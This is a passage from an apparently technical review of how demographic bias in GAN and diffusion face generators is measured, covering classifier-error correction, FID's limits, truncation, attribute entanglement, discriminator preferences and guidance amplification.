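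Teo and colleagues conclude that some published improvements in fairness are smaller than the measurement error. In one case FD fell from 0.107 to 0.105, so the larger group's share went from 57.57% to 57.43%. The best classifier in the table was off by more than 3 points. This comparison is somewhat too strict, because a classifier that makes the same errors on two generators still ranks their shares correctly. But even with 10,000 images, chance typically moves a share by about half a point, so a gain of 0.14 points is weak evidence of progress.

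Classifier errors affect bias shift less if the same classifier labels both the data and the generated images, as in the study by Zhang and colleagues. The term b then cancels, and the measured shift is (a − b) times the true one. With the rates in the example, a true shift of 1 point would be measured as 0.87 points. The original FD has a similar advantage because Choi and colleagues also ran the classifier on a set of reference images. Studies that compare a raw count with a fixed target such as 50/50 do not have this advantage.

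CLEAM's accuracy depends on its estimates of a and b, especially for small groups. If the classifier in the example misclassifies 2% of other faces instead of 3%, the corrected share should be 5.1%, and if it misclassifies 4%, the share should be 2.9%. These rates are usually measured on labelled photographs and may differ for generated images. Teo and colleagues found similar rates on their hand-labelled faces, but Choi and colleagues warn that accurate classifiers can still misclassify some kinds of generated images.

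The correction also requires labels, so d'Audiffret and colleagues could not apply it to race, which CelebA-HQ does not label. Where the labels are unreliable, as they are for "young", the corrected figure is the share that CelebA's annotators would have reported. In a test with real CelebA photographs mixed in known proportions, a group defined by this attribute made up 90% of the photographs but was estimated at 69% before correction. CLEAM raised the estimate to 90.5%, but the 90% figure was itself based on the annotators' labels.

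### Why FID is a poor substitute

FID against the training data rewards a generator for copying their skew, but even a reference set with the desired proportions is not very sensitive to a small group. Let d be the difference between the group's average Inception features and everyone else's. If the group's share is p in the reference set and q in the generated images, and the images are otherwise alike, the first term of FID is

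‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² = (q − p)² ‖d‖²

Losing a 4% group completely adds 0.0016‖d‖² to the first term. A generator with a 68/32 split, scored against a balanced reference set, adds 0.0324‖d‖², about 20 times as much. The second term, which compares the spread of the features, also responds to these changes, but neither term identifies which group is affected. The difference d may also be small, because Inception was trained to recognise objects, not to tell people apart.

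Choi and colleagues computed FID against a version of CelebA with equal numbers of women and men, so that the score would reflect fairness as well as quality. They warned that it could still favour generators trained on more data with little or no bias correction, because these produce slightly better pictures. A change in the score may therefore come from the proportions of women and men, the quality of the images, or both.

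The choice of reference set alone can have a large effect on FID. d'Audiffret and colleagues report three FIDs for the same uncorrected diffusion model: 54.9 against a set balanced by gender, 62.8 against one balanced by race and 73.9 against one balanced by eyeglasses. FID also doesn't reliably follow the distance from the target. The uncorrected FFHQ model in the study by Luan and colleagues had an FID of 48.6 against a set with 20% women and 55.7 against one with 70% women. Its FID was better against the first set, even though by FD it was further from that target (0.37) than from the second (0.33).

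Proportions and quality are clearer when reported separately, with quality compared group by group. In *Limitations of Face Image Generation* (2023), Rosenberg, Ahmed and colleagues had people rate faces from two text-to-image models on a five-point scale. Faces from majority groups received higher ratings, a difference that neither FD nor a single FID could have shown. The automatic scores the researchers tested for face edits did not agree with people's judgements, so human ratings were hard to replace. This may have changed for 2026 models.

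### Race, skin tone and gender as categories

Perceived race depends on the whole face, including its features, hair and skin. Skin tone is a narrower property, measured on a scale from light to dark. The Fitzpatrick scale, from dermatology, has six types, and the newer Monk scale has ten shades. Smith and colleagues describe audits that aim for equal shares of six skin tones, and *INFELM* uses the shape of the face to classify skin tone more precisely.

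Annotators using a skin-tone scale do not have to guess a person's race, and the scale can reveal differences within a racial group. Race labels would not show, for instance, that a generator's many Black faces were all light-skinned. But lighting and make-up alter skin tone in a picture, and a generator could cover the whole scale evenly without producing a single East Asian face. An audit that uses both measures would detect either failure, but the choice of measure often depends on which labels or classifiers already exist.

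The main objection to fixed race categories is that their boundaries are arbitrary and differ between studies. *EquiSteer* has a separate Latino category, while Luan and colleagues group Latino faces with white ones. Rosenberg and colleagues use only white, Black, East Asian and Indian. A face that fits none of a study's categories either gets the nearest label or isn't counted.

Binary gender labels have a similar problem. A classifier with two labels assigns every androgynous face to one of them, so never producing such faces does not worsen a generator's FD score. Zhang and colleagues use CelebA's labels but criticise its two-gender scheme as a simplified view of people. They add that the labels reflect the norms of the time and culture in which the dataset was made.

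Researchers who use these categories mostly cite practical reasons. Teo and colleagues use only two-valued attributes because larger sets of labels are scarce, and they acknowledge that human labels may themselves be biased. Rosenberg and colleagues adopt terminology from a widely cited audit of face-analysis systems, which makes results easier to compare. Zhang and colleagues note that one can split an attribute with many values into a series of yes-or-no questions. *Debias Anything* lets the user describe the attribute in words, so it can steer towards properties that no dataset has labelled. The paper acknowledges, however, that the classifiers used to check the result may still impose two genders and four races.

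The scarcity of labels explains the practice but does not justify it, and is a weakening excuse now that general-purpose models can label pictures from a written description. A better defence is that crude categories are enough to detect a large skew. No reasonable change of boundaries would turn the 4% share of Black faces in FFHQ into an equal share. The same categories are much less suited to showing that a generator is fair, because an FD of zero applies only to the groups the researchers counted.

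## GANs: proportions, stereotypes, truncation and image quality

The easiest way to test whether a GAN keeps the proportions of its training data is to train it on datasets of known composition, as Maluleke and colleagues did for perceived race.

### GANs trained on controlled mixes of faces

Maluleke and colleagues drew three sets of 12,000 faces from FairFace: one 80% Black and 20% white, one half and half, and one 20% Black and 80% white. On each set they trained StyleGAN2-ADA, a version of StyleGAN2 adapted to small training sets, at 128×128 pixels. They also sampled faces from a model trained on FFHQ. Crowd workers labelled 1,000 faces from each generator, with three workers judging each face. The researchers excluded faces labelled as neither Black nor white, or as impossible to determine, and calculated what share of the rest were labelled Black.

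| Training set | Black share in training | Black share in generated faces |
|---|---|---|
| FFHQ | 5.5% | 5.7% ± 1.7 |
| 20% Black, 80% white | 20% | 20.7% ± 3.1 |
| 50% Black, 50% white | 50% | 51.3% ± 3.7 |
| 80% Black, 20% white | 80% | 78.4% ± 3.1 |

The FFHQ figure is 5.5% instead of 4% because the calculation leaves out the 27% of faces labelled as neither.

Maluleke and colleagues conclude that the generators preserve the racial make-up of their data. For the three FairFace sets this is well supported, but for FFHQ the test is too weak to say much about Black faces. About 730 of the 1,000 faces are labelled Black or white, so the margin of error for a share of 5.5% is

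1.96 × √(0.055 × 0.945 / 730) = 0.017

or 1.7 percentage points. A generator that lost a quarter of its Black faces would produce about 4.1%, which is only 1.4 points lower, so the loss could easily pass unseen. The 5.5% is itself an estimate from a sample of the same size, which adds to the uncertainty.

In all three unbalanced sets, the smaller group made up a slightly larger share of the generated images than of the training data, which is the opposite of amplification. Each difference could be due to chance, but together they make strong amplification by this kind of GAN unlikely.

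### An earlier study that found amplification

Jain, Olmo and colleagues (2020) got a very different result in *Imperfect ImaGANation*. They collected 17,245 headshots of engineering professors at US universities, reduced them to 64×64 pixels, and trained two GANs, DCGAN and ProGAN, on them. DCGAN is an early design that remained popular because it needs little computing power. ProGAN is the model for which Karras, Aila and colleagues made CelebA-HQ. Jain and colleagues trained each model three times from different random starting points and took 50 faces from each run.

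According to crowd workers, 20% of the professors in the original photographs had mostly feminine features and 24% had non-white skin. In DCGAN's output, these shares fell to 6.67% (10 of 150 faces) and 1.33% (2 of 150). In ProGAN's output, the share of non-white faces fell to 11.33%, but the share with mostly feminine features did not clearly change.

The 24% baseline comes from only 50 photographs, so it has a margin of error of about 12 points. DCGAN lost far too many non-white faces for this margin to explain, but ProGAN's loss is less certain. Jain and colleagues also ran Microsoft's face-analysis software on 5,000 photographs and 5,000 faces from each GAN. It classified 16.5% of the photographs as female, compared with 11.8% of DCGAN's faces. ProGAN's share was 1.7 points lower than the photographs', with a reported p-value of 0.09, above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance.

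The better model therefore shifted the proportions less, which fits the finding that the still newer StyleGAN2-ADA barely shifted them. The amount of training also differed greatly. Fifty passes through the professors' headshots come to about 860,000 image views, while Maluleke and colleagues trained each of their FairFace models for 25 million. A GAN trained on few examples of a rare group may not learn to generate it. DCGAN's near-total loss of non-white faces comes close to mode dropping, which researchers have also seen in GANs that leave people out of generated scenes.

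Some of the missing faces may have been generated but too badly drawn to recognise. When Jain and colleagues required more workers to agree on a label, the shares of DCGAN faces labelled female or non-white fell, while the shares labelled male or white did not. Similarly, annotators could not determine the race of about 15% of the faces from Maluleke and colleagues' FairFace models, so the reported proportions cover only the faces whose race annotators could determine.

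The two studies used different photographs, models, training lengths and racial categories, so comparing them can't show which difference matters most. Training DCGAN on the datasets that Maluleke and colleagues built would separate the effect of the model from the effect of the data.

### How truncation removes small groups

The counts above come from plain sampling, but many people who use StyleGAN models apply truncation. These models first turn the random vector into a second vector, w, which then controls the image. Truncation moves w towards the average of all such vectors:

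w′ = mean + ψ(w − mean)

Setting ψ (psi) to 1 changes nothing, while setting it to 0 makes every image the same average face. According to *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks*, this average face is similar for all networks trained on FFHQ. Negative values of ψ produce a face on the opposite side of the average, flipping attributes such as age, glasses, hair length, colouring and often gender.

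Truncation improves image quality because a generator learns least about rare kinds of images in its training data. These images tend to lie far from the average, where few random draws land, and truncation avoids them. A common setting is 0.5, according to *Sequential training of GANs against GAN-classifiers reveals correlated "knowledge gaps"* (2023).

Maluleke and colleagues found that the share of Black faces in their FFHQ model's output fell from 4% without truncation to 0% at ψ = 0.5. A sample of 1,000 with no Black faces is compatible with a true share of up to about 0.3%.

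A simplified model shows why the loss is so large. Suppose each face has a position along one direction in latent space, these positions follow a standard bell curve, and a group consists of all faces beyond some threshold. If the group makes up 4% of faces, the threshold is 1.75 standard deviations from the average. Truncation multiplies every position by ψ. At ψ = 0.75, a face stays in the group only if it started beyond 1.75 / 0.75 = 2.33 standard deviations, as 1% of faces do. At ψ = 0.5, it must have started beyond 3.5, as only 0.02% do.

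| Group's share without truncation | At ψ = 0.75 | At ψ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 37% | 31% |
| 20% | 13% | 5% |
| 4% | 1% | 0.02% |

Small groups lose by far the largest fraction of their faces. If the true share were 0.02%, a sample of 1,000 would contain no Black faces about four times out of five, so the model is consistent with the crowd workers' count. The model is still crude, because the vectors w do not follow a bell curve exactly and a single threshold does not cleanly separate a racial group from the rest.

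To follow the effect in smaller steps, Maluleke and colleagues replaced the crowd workers with a race classifier, which matched FairFace's labels for 84% of 1,000 photographs and was somewhat more accurate than the workers. They generated 10,000 images at each of eleven truncation levels. The classifier is too inaccurate to measure a 4% share well, but it can show a trend. In every unbalanced model, the larger group's share grew as ψ fell, so white faces disappeared in the generator trained on 80% Black faces. Truncation favours whichever faces are close to the average, and in FFHQ those are mostly white.

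Annotators were shown pairs of faces from the FFHQ model and had to pick the one more likely to be fake. They judged faces made at ψ = 0.5 to be more real than untruncated faces in 58.7% of comparisons. They also slightly preferred white faces to Black ones, and truncation produces more white faces. If they had a similar preference for white faces over all non-white faces, this could account for perhaps 3 of the 8.7 points above an even split. The rest most likely comes from truncated images being cleaner.

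FID, by contrast, does reflect the loss of variety in this case. *Sequential training of GANs* reports that it worsened from about 37 to about 81 at ψ = 0.5 because the images had become less varied. The same paper found that a classifier trained to detect truncated faces from one StyleGAN2 model also worked on those from another, independently trained model. Truncated faces from different models are evidently similar, so switching to another FFHQ model is unlikely to bring the missing groups back.

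Truncation also affects face sets made for research. For the 2025 face set *Capturing variability in children's faces*, researchers generated 50,000 faces at ψ = 0.75 with a StyleGAN2 model trained on FFHQ. The first author then searched them by hand for children aged 3 to 12, until there were 80 to 100 in each of five perceived racial categories. Smaller groups were therefore still present at 0.75, but getting a balanced set required sorting through a large number of faces.

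An alternative is to move each image towards the average of its own group. *Art Creation with Multi-Conditional StyleGANs* (2022) does this for a generator that produces paintings from a description. Ordinary truncation gradually turned a requested flower painting into something else, while truncation towards the average flower painting kept the flowers. The same method could in principle preserve racial proportions, but it needs a generator trained with race labels, and the images within each group would still become less varied. *Scaling up GANs for Text-to-Image Synthesis* (2023) uses a similar method for text prompts and compares the trade-off to guidance in diffusion models, which also makes images match the prompt better but vary less.

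### Attributes that change together

A GAN copies correlations from its data, such as the one between glasses and age. These correlations also appear when someone edits a generated face, because of how the GAN stores them.

*Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing* (2019) introduced a way to measure this. Its researchers generated 500,000 faces with a ProGAN trained on CelebA-HQ and had a classifier score each for age, gender, eyeglasses, smile and pose. For each attribute they took the 10,000 highest-scoring and 10,000 lowest-scoring faces and used most of these to find a flat boundary in latent space that separates the two groups. The direction at right angles to the boundary, n, is the direction in which the attribute changes fastest. To edit a face with latent vector z, one moves it a distance α along that direction:

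z′ = z + αn

Suppose two attributes depend on the positions n₁·z and n₂·z, where n₁ and n₂ are directions of length 1. The entries of z are independent random numbers with the same spread, so the correlation between the two positions is n₁·n₂, the cosine of the angle between the directions. Independent attributes therefore have directions at right angles, while a correlation of 0.4 requires an angle of about 66 degrees. In this simple picture, a generator can reproduce a correlation in its data only by tilting the directions towards each other.

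The measurements fit this quite well:

| Pair of attributes | Cosine between directions | Correlation in generated faces |
|---|---|---|
| Older and eyeglasses | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| Male and eyeglasses | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Older and male | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| Older and smiling | 0.04 | 0.02 |

Moving a face one unit towards "eyeglasses" therefore also moves it 0.38 units towards "older" and 0.52 units towards "male". *InterFaceGAN* (2020), an extended version of the study, found these correlations very close to those in the CelebA-HQ photographs. It also found that the correlations differ between collections, with smiling and gender linked in FFHQ but not in CelebA-HQ.

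The extended study then edited 2,000 faces and scored them again. Adding glasses raised the age score a lot, but making a face older barely changed the glasses score, although the simple picture predicts a link in both directions. This is probably because glasses are rare in CelebA-HQ, so a small shift towards them seldom makes them appear. The scores also come from a classifier trained on CelebA's labels, which may rate a face as older because it wears glasses. However, other features also age in the published examples when glasses are added, so the classifier can't fully explain the higher age scores.

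Replacing n₁ with n₁ − (n₁·n₂)n₂ can reduce such side effects, because it removes the part of one direction that overlaps with the other. With this correction, the CelebA-HQ model could add glasses without changing age or gender much. The correction works less well in StyleGAN's w space. *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* explains why the z and w spaces differ, using the example of a training set without long-haired men. Random vectors z fill their space without gaps, so the generator has to bend the space around the missing combination. The vectors w don't have to follow a fixed distribution, so their space can be much less bent.

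In that second space, the directions for different attributes are almost at right angles, yet making a face older still added glasses. The 2019 study suggests that StyleGAN had learned age and glasses as a single style. The age direction barely overlaps with the separate glasses direction, so the correction has almost nothing to remove. Directions at right angles therefore do not prove that two attributes are independent.

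Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, examined a StyleGAN2 model trained on FFHQ. They wanted sets of faces that differed in only one attribute, to test gender classifiers. They had people label 5,000 generated faces for attributes including gender, age, skin colour and hair length, because a classifier's own biases would have affected the latent-space directions used to change each attribute.

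Shortening a face's hair also made the face more masculine. Applying the same kind of correction for several attributes at once removed most of this effect. In the photographs of CelebA-HQ and FFHQ, hair length is also correlated with skin colour, even among people of the same perceived gender. However, the skin-colour direction was already almost at right angles to the others, and the correction made no clear difference. A correlation in the data therefore does not always produce a visible side effect, so each pair of attributes has to be checked.

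Other side effects remained after the correction. Lengthening a man's hair often gave him a beard, perhaps because long-haired men in the photographs tend to have beards, though Balakrishnan and colleagues could not rule out that their method had added the link. Making a dark-skinned man look female tended to add earrings. The method can remove only stereotypes that someone has labelled, and nobody had labelled earrings, so there was no direction to correct for.

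GANs that translate whole photographs from one collection into the style of another can have the same problem. Jain and colleagues trained one to make CelebA celebrities look like engineering professors. It added glasses, but also lightened the skin of non-white celebrities and gave women more masculine features. They show selected examples without a count, so it is unclear how often this happened.

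### Image quality by perceived race

To compare image quality between groups, Maluleke and colleagues pooled 3,000 faces from their three FairFace models and collected 54,000 comparisons in which annotators picked the face more likely to be fake. They ranked the faces from these comparisons using the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each face i a strength sᵢ such that it beats face j with probability sᵢ / (sᵢ + sⱼ).

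The best faces of each race came mostly from the model trained on the most faces of that race. Of the 25 highest-ranked white faces, 18 came from the model trained on 80% white faces and none from the one trained on 20%. Of the 25 highest-ranked Black faces, 19 came from the model trained on 80% Black faces and 2 from the one trained on 20%. A model that makes more faces of one race has more chances to make an excellent one, so Maluleke and colleagues adjusted for this. After the adjustment, the pattern remained among the top 25, though it was less regular for Black faces, and it almost disappeared among the top 500. More training examples of a group seem to improve its very best pictures, but the evidence that they improve typical ones is weak.

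White faces also ranked higher overall. They made up 48% of the top quarter and 15% of the bottom quarter, while Black faces made up 26% and 32%. To test whether the generators were responsible, Maluleke and colleagues gave annotators 1,700 pairs of real FairFace photographs, each pairing a Black person with a white person. The annotators judged the white face to be more real in 55.2% of pairs (±2.3 points), so part of the gap exists without any generator. That part could come from the annotators, whose race is unknown, or from better photographs of white people, and this comparison can't separate the two.

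The raw counts that Maluleke and colleagues published allow a closer comparison, using only pairs in which both faces came from the same generator:

| Source of both faces | White face preferred over Black face |
|---|---|
| Model trained on 80% white faces | 60.4% |
| Model trained on 50% white faces | 59.5% |
| Model trained on 20% white faces | 54.7% |
| Real photographs | 55.2% |

When the training set was 80% Black, the preference was about the same as for real photographs, and with fewer Black training faces it was four or five points stronger. This suggests that the generator adds to the gap when Black faces are not in the majority. But the same images appear in many comparisons, so the uncertainty is larger than it would be with the same number of independent judgements, and the difference could be due to chance.

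In *Are GANs Biased?* (2022), Guo, Zhu and Huang measured image quality by how easily people detect fakes. They mixed 200 real FFHQ photographs with 200 faces from StyleGAN2 and asked five crowd workers to judge whether each one was real. Workers judged generated faces with lighter skin to be real 39.1% of the time, compared with 28.7% for those with darker skin (p = 0.011). The published figures imply that workers mistook about 29% of the real photographs for fakes in both groups, so a general suspicion of darker faces does not explain the gap in this run.

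However, the result changed with the question and the pay. When Guo and colleagues also asked workers for the eye colour of each face, to make them look more closely, the pass rates were 40.9% for darker skin and 40.2% for lighter skin. When they tripled the pay, darker faces again passed slightly less often, but the difference was no longer significant. It was significant again at the lower pay when they asked about gender instead of eye colour. The result therefore reflects how people make quick judgements as much as it reflects the generator.

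*Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making* (2026) used faces that people correctly classify as real or fake between 64% and 84% of the time. The researchers chose them from an existing set of 400 real faces and 400 faces made with StyleGAN2. They tried to balance the racial groups, but their 40 generated faces were 16 Black, 14 East Asian, 9 South Asian and only 1 white. Almost all the generated white faces must have been outside the range, probably because too few people recognised them as fake. Generated faces that more than 84% of people can spot should be uncommon. This would fit the idea that StyleGAN2 makes white faces more convincingly than others, but the researchers did not design the selection to test it.

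### What a GAN's discriminator scores highly

Human judges bring their own preferences to every one of these comparisons. Grissom, Lei and colleagues (2024), in *Examining Pathological Bias in a Generative Adversarial Network Discriminator*, avoided this by scoring the FFHQ photographs with the discriminator of a StyleGAN3 model that NVIDIA had trained on FFHQ. People then labelled the perceived race of samples from the 100 highest-scoring and 100 lowest-scoring faces.

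In the top group, 74% of the faces were white and none were Black. White faces were hardly overrepresented, since 69% of FFHQ is white. If 4% of the photographs show Black people, a random sample of 100 faces would include no Black faces about one time in sixty. The bottom group is much stronger evidence, because Black faces were its largest racial group despite being rare in FFHQ.

Some of this reflects brightness. The discriminator's scores rose steadily with luminance (how light an image is), and images with more red also scored higher. Very bright photographs and pink hair are both rare in FFHQ, yet pink hair appeared in many of the highest-scoring images. Grissom and colleagues therefore argue that the discriminator has biases of its own, beyond the make-up of its data.

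A second test used 1,043 face photographs from Google Image Search, which crowd workers rated for perceived race, skin tone and hair length. White men with short hair scored highest. Long hair lowered men's scores, though least for Asian men. Black men with long hair scored lowest of any group. Women's scores differed little by race, except that Black women scored lower if they had long hair. In a statistical model that combined the ratings, long hair and dark skin lowered the score most.

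Comparing faces with known labels makes it less likely that a few odd FFHQ pictures caused the result, but it doesn't isolate race. The photographs still differed in lighting, camera and hairstyle, and they were found with different search terms. Grissom and colleagues searched for Black men with locs because searching for Black men with short hair gave inconsistent results. They also studied only one trained model. Separating the effect of the training data from that of the network's design would require training the same discriminator on a balanced set and scoring the same photographs again.

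It is also unclear how much such scores affect the generated faces. Training pushes the generator towards images that the discriminator scores highly, so a lasting preference for light skin should reduce the number of dark-skinned faces. Grissom and colleagues did not count the dark-skinned faces in the generator's output. Maluleke and colleagues did so for StyleGAN2-ADA and found no such reduction, and StyleGAN3 uses the same discriminator design as StyleGAN2. One possible explanation is that the discriminator's preferences change during training, as it and the generator respond to each other, and that the released discriminator shows only its final preferences. High scores don't predict which faces a GAN makes most often. Grissom and colleagues cite earlier work that found white women to be the most common output of StyleGAN2, but the discriminator gave its highest scores to short-haired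 white men.

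## Diffusion models: how far they shift the proportions of the data

Two research teams disagree about whether unconditional diffusion models keep the proportions of their training data. Perera and Patel concluded in 2023 that diffusion models amplify imbalances, and do so more than GANs. In 2025, Zhang and colleagues found only small shifts, and their best diffusion model shifted less than their GAN. Both teams used versions of the same diffusion design, ADM, so the type of model can't explain the disagreement.

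### Amplification on FFHQ and FairFace

Perera and Patel trained one diffusion model on all of FFHQ and another on the 28,760 FairFace photographs labelled Black or white. They generated as many faces from each model as it had training images, then used classifiers to assign the attributes.

| Training set and group | Share in training data | Share in generated faces |
|---|---|---|
| FFHQ, women | 55.3% | 58% |
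| FairFace subset, men | 51.4% | 54% |
| FairFace subset, white faces | 57.5% | 66% |

All three shifts amplify imbalances in the training data, and the shift in race is the most serious. The share of Black faces fell from 42.5% in the training data to 34% in the generated images, a relative drop of one fifth.

The samples are so large that chance would move these shares by less than 0.6 points. Classifier errors are a more plausible cause, but they probably don't explain the whole shift. The race classifier labelled 97% of real photographs correctly. Even if every error had turned a Black face into a white one, the white share would have risen by only about 3 points. However, the classifier may do worse on generated faces, especially flawed ones, and nobody labelled those by hand.

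The age results are unusable because the percentages printed for the generated faces are identical to the training figures in all seven age bands. Yet according to the discussion, the share of people over 50 fell. This may be true, since the age chart could be correct even though the text is wrong, but the printed percentages don't show how large the fall was.

Perera and Patel then trained models on smaller sets of 300, 700, 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 images, each balanced for the attribute under study. The proportions in the diffusion models' output shifted erratically. On FFHQ, the models produced mostly women after training on 300 or 10,000 images, more men than women after 1,000, and nearly equal numbers after 700 or 5,000. On FairFace, they favoured women more strongly as the set grew, although the model trained on the full subset had favoured men. They also favoured white faces, most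 strongly after training on 5,000 or 10,000 images.

StyleGAN2-ADA, trained on the same sets, kept the racial balance at every set size, as Maluleke and colleagues had found. It kept the gender balance on the larger sets but consistently produced too few faces aged 11 to 20 or over 60.

When the training set is very small, copying probably explains part of the diffusion models' behaviour. Perera and Patel found that models trained on few images often reproduced training photographs, and reproduced some much more often than others. The proportions in the output then depend on which photographs the model repeats.

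That doesn't explain the strong preference for white faces at 5,000 and 10,000 images. The high FID scores suggest that these models were simply poor. The diffusion models trained on the two larger race-balanced sets scored between 89 and 106, depending on the group, while the GANs scored between 17 and 28. Another diffusion model of the same design scored about 49, roughly half as high, when trained on 10,000 images from the same source, FairFace, balanced by gender instead of race. The race-balanced models seem to have trained badly, so their output is weak evidence of what a good diffusion model would do.

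### Small shifts on CelebA

Zhang and colleagues trained diffusion models of three sizes and BigGAN, a GAN design from 2018, on CelebA images cropped to 128×128 pixels. They averaged the size of the bias shift separately for two groups of attributes. For clear-cut attributes, such as eyeglasses, hats and gender, the large diffusion model's average shift fell to 0.71 points during training. For attributes on a spectrum, such as "young", "attractive" and "heavy makeup", its lowest value was 3.25 points. A second set of models, trained on photographs of clothes, gave similar results of 0.98 and 4.73 points.

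Even the 0.71 points may not come entirely from the generator. The comparison used CelebA's validation photographs, which show about 1,000 celebrities who are not in the training set. The share of women among 1,000 celebrities can easily differ by 1.6 points from the share among the 8,000 in the training set. Zhang and colleagues checked for sampling error by drawing 10,000 images from the validation set, but that check can't detect a difference between the two groups of celebrities.

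On the other hand, a small average shift can include a large relative loss for a rare attribute. If 2% of faces have an attribute, a shift of 0.71 percentage points could remove about a third of them. The average also combines attributes whose proportions barely change with others that change more.

### Why attributes on a spectrum shift more

Zhang and colleagues attribute the gap between 0.71 and 3.25 points to the position of the classifier's threshold. A classifier scores each face for an attribute and labels it "yes" if the score exceeds the threshold.

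Suppose that scores for "young" run from 0 to 100, with a threshold of 50. A generator reproduces the training faces almost perfectly but makes skin slightly smoother, which raises every face's score by one point. Only faces that would have scored between 49 and 50 change label. Age varies continuously, so many faces lie near the threshold. If 300 out of 10,000 are in that range, the share of "young" faces rises by 3 percentage points.

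Suppose the scores for eyeglasses also rise by one point. Almost every face clearly has or lacks glasses, so nearly all scores are close to 0 or 100. If only 5 of the 10,000 faces score between 49 and 50, the share with glasses rises by 0.05 percentage points. The scores have risen equally for both attributes, but the measured shift is 60 times as large for "young".

In general, if f(x) is the density of scores, t the threshold and δ the amount by which all scores rise, then

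bias shift = ∫ f(x) dx from t − δ to t, or roughly δ · f(t) for a small δ

The shift therefore depends on the density of scores at the threshold. Zhang and colleagues put an attribute in the spectrum group if this density was above 0.01.

The grouping is somewhat circular, because it uses the same property that is meant to explain the result. But it largely matches how often two people agreed on CelebA's labels in tests by Wu and colleagues. Most of the clear-cut attributes had at least 85% agreement, and most of those on a spectrum had less. The main exception is "pale skin", which is clear-cut for the classifier even though people often disagree about it.

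A 3-point rise in "young" faces could thus mean that every face looks slightly younger, or that 3% of the faces have changed from old to young. The label counts are the same in both cases. To tell them apart, Zhang and colleagues compared the full distributions of scores using earth mover's distance, which measures how much of one distribution has to move, and how far, to match the other. The distances were generally low, which makes many small changes more likely than large exchanges between groups. The evidence is weaker for rare groups, because losing a group that makes up 1% of the faces moves only 1% of the distribution.

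This account does not explain away Perera and Patel's results. Both classifiers that Zhang and colleagues tested separated men and women clearly, so a slight change in the images should have little effect on how they label gender. CelebA has no race labels, so Zhang and colleagues could not test whether classifiers separate Black and white faces as clearly.

### Model size and image scores

Zhang and colleagues excluded the smallest of the three diffusion models because its faces were not realistic. Of the other two, the smaller model shifted the proportions of the data more than the larger one did, for both groups of attributes.

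BigGAN also shifted the proportions considerably more than the large diffusion model did, although it scored about as well on feature likelihood divergence, a measure that combines image quality, variety and novelty. By the end of training, its shifts were similar to those of the small diffusion model, which had a worse score. BigGAN and the small diffusion model both produced washed-out faces with less variety and detail.

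In the small model, the average shift grew after 300,000 training steps, while the image score hardly changed. Developers usually use the image score to choose which saved version of a model to release, so they may choose one that is further from the data's proportions than an earlier version was.

Zhang and colleagues found that the larger model shifted the proportions less, whereas *Deeper Diffusion Models Amplify Bias* found more amplification in larger models. These results don't necessarily conflict, because Zhang and colleagues widened the layers, while the other paper added layers. Neither result shows what happens when a model becomes both deeper and wider, as most newer ones do.

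### GANs and diffusion models under one classifier

Muñoz, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering Bias in Face Generation Models*, applied the same set of classifiers to faces from two diffusion models and three GANs. One table in the paper is titled as a distribution of attributes but contains similarity scores, which measure how alike the faces within a group are. The next table repeats these scores with an extra decimal place. The entries for the diffusion model of Ho and colleagues, 0.44 for women and 0.41 for men, are therefore not the proportions of women and men among its faces.

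The shares of men and women in each age band do appear in a later table. Adding up the bands gives the following shares of women:

| Generator | Type | Training data | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model of Ho and colleagues | Diffusion | CelebA | 71% |
| Latent diffusion | Diffusion | CelebA | 66% |
| StyleGAN2 | GAN | CelebA | 61% |
| StyleGAN2 | GAN | FFHQ | 42% |
| CIPS, which computes each pixel separately | GAN | FFHQ | 42% |

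Nobody can calculate a bias shift from the CelebA rows, because Muñoz and colleagues did not run their classifier on the training photographs. The rows look like amplification, since about 58% of CelebA's faces are labelled female, and the diffusion models are further from that figure than the GAN is. The best-known versions of both diffusion models were trained on CelebA-HQ, which may have a different share of women from the full CelebA. If the test used those versions, the three models were not all trained on the same data.

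The FFHQ rows show how much the missing baseline matters. Women are a majority of the labelled FFHQ photographs, but only 42% of the output of each FFHQ generator. Two such different designs are unlikely to reduce the share of women to the same figure. A better explanation is that the classifier mistakes some women for men.

The results for age are similar. About a quarter of FFHQ's faces are 20 or younger, but only 3% of StyleGAN2's and under 1% of CIPS's fell into the band up to 19. The classifier may have overestimated children's ages, or truncation may have removed children's faces. In the study's text, every latent-diffusion face in the youngest band is labelled as a woman, but the table lists 0.1% men and no women in that band. The study is evidence that all these generators produce mostly white adults between 20 and 40, but not that diffusion models amplify imbalances in the data more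 than GANs do.

### How guidance strengthens an imbalance

Many diffusion models are steered during sampling towards a request, such as "smiling" or "a photo of a nurse". Users can set the strength of this steering, which is called guidance. None of the models discussed so far were steered this way. Zhang and colleagues deliberately left guidance out because it reduces variety.

In classifier guidance, a separate classifier looks at the noisy image at every step and estimates how likely it is to meet the request. The sampler then nudges the image in the direction that raises this estimate. If p(x) is the probability that the unguided model makes image x, c(x) the classifier's estimate and w the guidance strength, the aim is to sample images in proportion to

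p(x) · c(x)^w

Suppose that 58% of the unguided faces are women, the request is "smiling", and the classifier gives every woman's face a 55% chance of smiling and every man's face 45%. The ratio of women to men among the guided faces is then (58 · 0.55^w) to (42 · 0.45^w).

| Guidance strength w | Women among the generated faces |
|---|---|
| 0 (request ignored) | 58% |
| 1 | 63% |
| 3 | 72% |
| 5 | 79% |
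| 13 | 95% |

At w = 1, the model produces the same share of women as among smiling people in the data. Higher values of w amplify the imbalance by compounding the small difference between 55% and 45%, so a weak link between smiling and gender becomes a strong one. If the classifier treated women and men identically, their shares would stay the same at every value of w.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales*, measured how the guidance scale affects the share of women in generated images, using CelebA at 64×64 pixels. They varied the scale from 0 to 13 and generated 256 images per setting, with six random seeds. The gap between the lowest and highest share of women was 20.6 percentage points for "smiling" and 39.2 for "blond hair".

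The second figure overstates the amplification. The base model was unconditional, so at strength 0 it ignored the request and made faces with any hair colour. Blond people in CelebA are mostly women, so a model that followed the request would already produce many more women. Smiling has a much weaker link to gender, so the 20.6-point figure is better evidence of what strong guidance adds.

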